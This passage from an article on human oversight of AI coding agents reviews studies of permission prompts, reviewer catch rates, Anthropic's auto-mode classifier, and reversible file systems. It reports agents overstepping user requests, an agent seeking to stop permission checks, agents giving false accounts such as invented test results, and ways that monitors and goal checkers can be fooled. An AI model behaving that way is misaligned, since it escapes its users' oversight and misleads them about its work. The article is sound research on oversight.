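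The team then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most looked harder at requests where they expected trouble, with 77% doing so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges and 64% for unexpected requests. This is a reasonable way to save effort if users can recognize dangerous requests at a glance.

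Experienced users also supervise differently. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study of Claude Code, and jc-aiwiki summarises its figures. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

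These users have moved from being in the loop, where they approve every step, to being on the loop, where they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This may be a better use of an expert's time, but the user has to interrupt before the damage is done, and an agent can delete a folder in an instant. The Decoder stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often, even though they give the agent far more freedom. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who dislike autonomous agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

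### How many bad requests people stop

About 70% of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they paid close attention to permissions. In tests, people have been less attentive than that. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

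Only 143 of the testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because the people who reached their fiftieth prompt had clicked quickly from the start. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work might do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with an automated check that it wanted to make the default.

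People did better in two studies where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

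| Test | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 1 per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | about 60% |

The prevalence effect probably explains some of this pattern, but the tasks also differed. Yan's participants only supervised. The paid testers thought they were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them, which is closer to how programmers encounter these prompts at work. The lowest figure may therefore be the most realistic, despite its other weaknesses.

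Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a request is bad even when they look closely. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had permission to make each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. Users often give short instructions without stating the limits, so a careful reviewer may have to guess what the instruction covered.

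### A command is not its effect

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Some reports describe real losses and others only a weakness that could cause one. The team traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the action would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

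Most of the failures of review therefore happened with no prompt on the screen. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to people turning prompts off when they face hundreds in a session. Public reports can't show how common such damage is, since people don't file reports about sessions that went well. The reports also don't identify users as the main cause. The team found a cause in the model in 168 reports and in the harness in 218.

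The 31 reports involve a problem that users can't fix by paying closer attention. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains, and the prompt doesn't show the contents. Long commands are no easier to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a multi-line script with error handling around the one instruction that mattered. Codex then offered to stop asking about that type of instruction, which would have let it edit any file in the same way.

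A user who approves such a command and loses their files is close to being a liability sink. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that users currently bear almost all the responsibility for oversight, although developers control what users can see.

A series of steps can also cause harm even when each step is permitted. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

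### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help by showing a different version to each of four groups of 20 people. The most detailed version quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one, for example, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. This version left the judgement to the reviewer.

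In the table, a hit is an unsafe request that the reviewer refused, and a false alarm is a harmless one they refused. The d′ and c values are calculated from the group totals.

| What the prompt showed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
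| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

With more information, people got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also became readier to refuse. This is a better result than for the Israeli radar analysts, since cues shifted their criterion but hardly changed their sensitivity. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by an estimated further 8 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a 20-point cut to a 4-point rise. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the summary.

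Reviewing requests took more time and effort with the consequence summary than with the short description. At the median speeds, 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and workload ratings rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale. People who make a hundred such decisions a day might soon skim the summaries too, and sessions of 12 requests are too short to test this.

To produce the summary, Hossain and colleagues built software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, it detected 89% of 120 forbidden steps. When it misses one, the reviewer reads a summary that makes an unsafe action look safe.

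### Asking less often and asking earlier

If long runs of prompts wear people out, harnesses could prompt them less often. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, and that designers should reserve the strongest warnings for actions that nobody can undo. Prompting less often could also make harmful actions a larger share of the prompts. Suppose 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful. If the harness prompts the user about only 20 actions, including both harmful ones, the user should refuse one prompt in ten.

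None of these studies tested that design on its own, and Anthropic's figures suggest its benefits would be limited. The testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, so the prompts would need to be better as well as fewer. The harness would also need to identify irreversible actions in advance, which it often can't do from the text of a command alone.

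Letting users write their own rules worked badly in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach they stopped was 20 percentage points lower (margin 8 to 32) than among people who had to approve each action.

The 35 participants who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions between them and let 148 through, so they stopped about 40%. They approved 133 of those 148 by hand, so most of the failures did not come from the rules themselves. Each participant wrote four rules, and 114 of the 140 rules were set to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group was more lenient. Counting the time spent writing rules, the group didn't reliably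 save time either.

Software could instead learn a user's preferences. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a tool that uses a developer's past decisions to judge when it can check in less often. In one test, a simulated developer's 95% approval rate led the tool to relax its checks on low-risk plans, but not on security-sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of permission prompts, so a tool that learned from those decisions would classify almost every user as permissive.

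It seems more promising to have users review a plan before the agent starts work. Plans are written in ordinary language, there are few of them, and users rejected 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual requests. These rejections suggest that people read plans and feel able to object, though a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they caught an error.

An agent may depart from its plan, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to the agent's later actions. Someone who approves "tidy up the old files" also hasn't seen the list of files. Plan review can catch a wrong goal early, but the risky steps still need separate checks.

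### Software that screens the routine actions

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. An AI classifier now does most of the approving. As Anthropic described the design earlier in the year, it has three levels:

1. Reading and searching go ahead without a check.
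2. So do edits inside the project folder, which users can normally review and reverse.
3. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, and blocks what looks dangerous or goes beyond the user's request.

When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed 116, and the testers refused 6 of these, or about 5%, which is lower than their average refusal rate. Counting a command as caught if either the classifier or a tester stopped it therefore raises the total only to 89.6%. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier in this test.

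The classifier did somewhat worse on actions from real work. Anthropic assembled 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone too far during employees' sessions, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect.

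In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a set of code changes, the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history. Human reviewers also struggle to judge whether a user has given permission, as the 75 "unsure" ratings show.

Anthropic also reports on sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on how many mild cases the safety systems flagged in each.

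An automated screener needs oversight too, and its alarms are hard to oversee. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. But if 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the screener would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A person who reviewed only the blocks would learn to expect false alarms and wouldn't see the two harmful actions that got through.

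Users may also assume that software has checked any action that runs without a permission prompt, as some Maven users reportedly assumed about old target records. If the system returns to manual approval after a series of blocked actions, it does so during the most difficult part of the session and relies on a user who may not have been following the work.

Even with these costs, manual approval isn't the better choice for ordinary coding, given how little the testers caught. Anthropic considers auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Before deciding, an organisation should find out whether its reviewers are that careful, which it could do by planting test requests.

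### Making mistakes reversible

Another approach is to let the agent act and make its actions easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After every command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can restore the files to an earlier state. The user reviews the combined changes at the end.

Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in 10. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the changes remained pending and the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 permission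 prompts per task instead of 0.9, with about the same success rate.

Nobody has shown that users would reject the bad changes. A program answered the prompts in these tests, and the 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. After a real session with hundreds of changed files, the final review could become one large prompt that people approve as quickly as the small ones. Still, the review has the advantage of showing effects instead of commands.

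Some actions can't be undone. About 17% of the harmful cases in Zhong and colleagues' collection involved leaked secrets, and a file system can't reverse a leak. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive locations. It doesn't cover payments or sent messages, which need a separate confirmation step.

### Practice without the agent

All of these remedies assume that the user can recognise a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens that ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who stop doing a task lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. Salerno and colleagues mention one piece of evidence, a study in which students who used coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

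Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors like those used in airports. Their position paper doesn't report a trial in which unaided practice raised reviewers' catch rate for agent actions. Half a day of such practice each week would take a tenth of a programmer's working time. The paper acknowledges that tracking reviewers' performance also amounts to workplace surveillance.

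One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the action to the person, whereas an agent acts and the person approves. The objection may still be partly right, because the skill that matters may shift from writing code to reading it. If so, reviewers might gain more from practising finding faults in other people's code than from writing their own.

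### How an agent differs from a target cue

In some ways, an agent's user has an easier job than a radar analyst or a Patriot crew, because the user can usually wait before deciding and many mistakes are reversible. Among the harmful cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, users recovered easily in 31%, recovered with substantial effort in 29%, and permanently lost something in 40%. The last figure may overstate how often losses are permanent, since people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored.

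The user can also question the agent, which an observer can't do with a box on a radar picture. But the answer comes from the system under review, which can produce a fluent argument for why it is right even when it is wrong. In 68% of the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

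Anthropic designed its classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on the test set of overreaching actions. People who approve plans and read summaries are still exposed to the agent's explanations.

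Other automated checks do depend on the agent's account. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a feature that keeps the agent working until a second model judges that it has met a goal. The second model sees only the conversation and doesn't open files or run commands, so the handbook recommends goals such as passing a named set of tests, whose results appear there. A goal like "finish the project" could pass just because the agent said it was done. Human reviewers can likewise look at the changed files and test results before they read the agent's summary.

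The last difference may matter most as agents improve. A person looking at a radar picture can usually recognise a launcher once they look in the right place, but a programmer reviewing a correct-looking change in an unfamiliar language may have no idea whether it is safe. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when many agents work together, the volume of activity can push oversight to its limit before people have a chance to intervene.

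As with Lavender's 20-second check, reviewers can't catch errors they have no means of recognising, however closely they look. A programmer who could recognise only 40% of an agent's harmful changes would approve the other 60%, however good the prompts were. To catch more, the organisation needs a reviewer who knows the subject, or a test that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the code. Errors are fairly easy to catch in software, because tests can expose many of them within minutes. Reid and colleagues give law as a harder case, because only a qualified practitioner can judge whether the agent's work is right.
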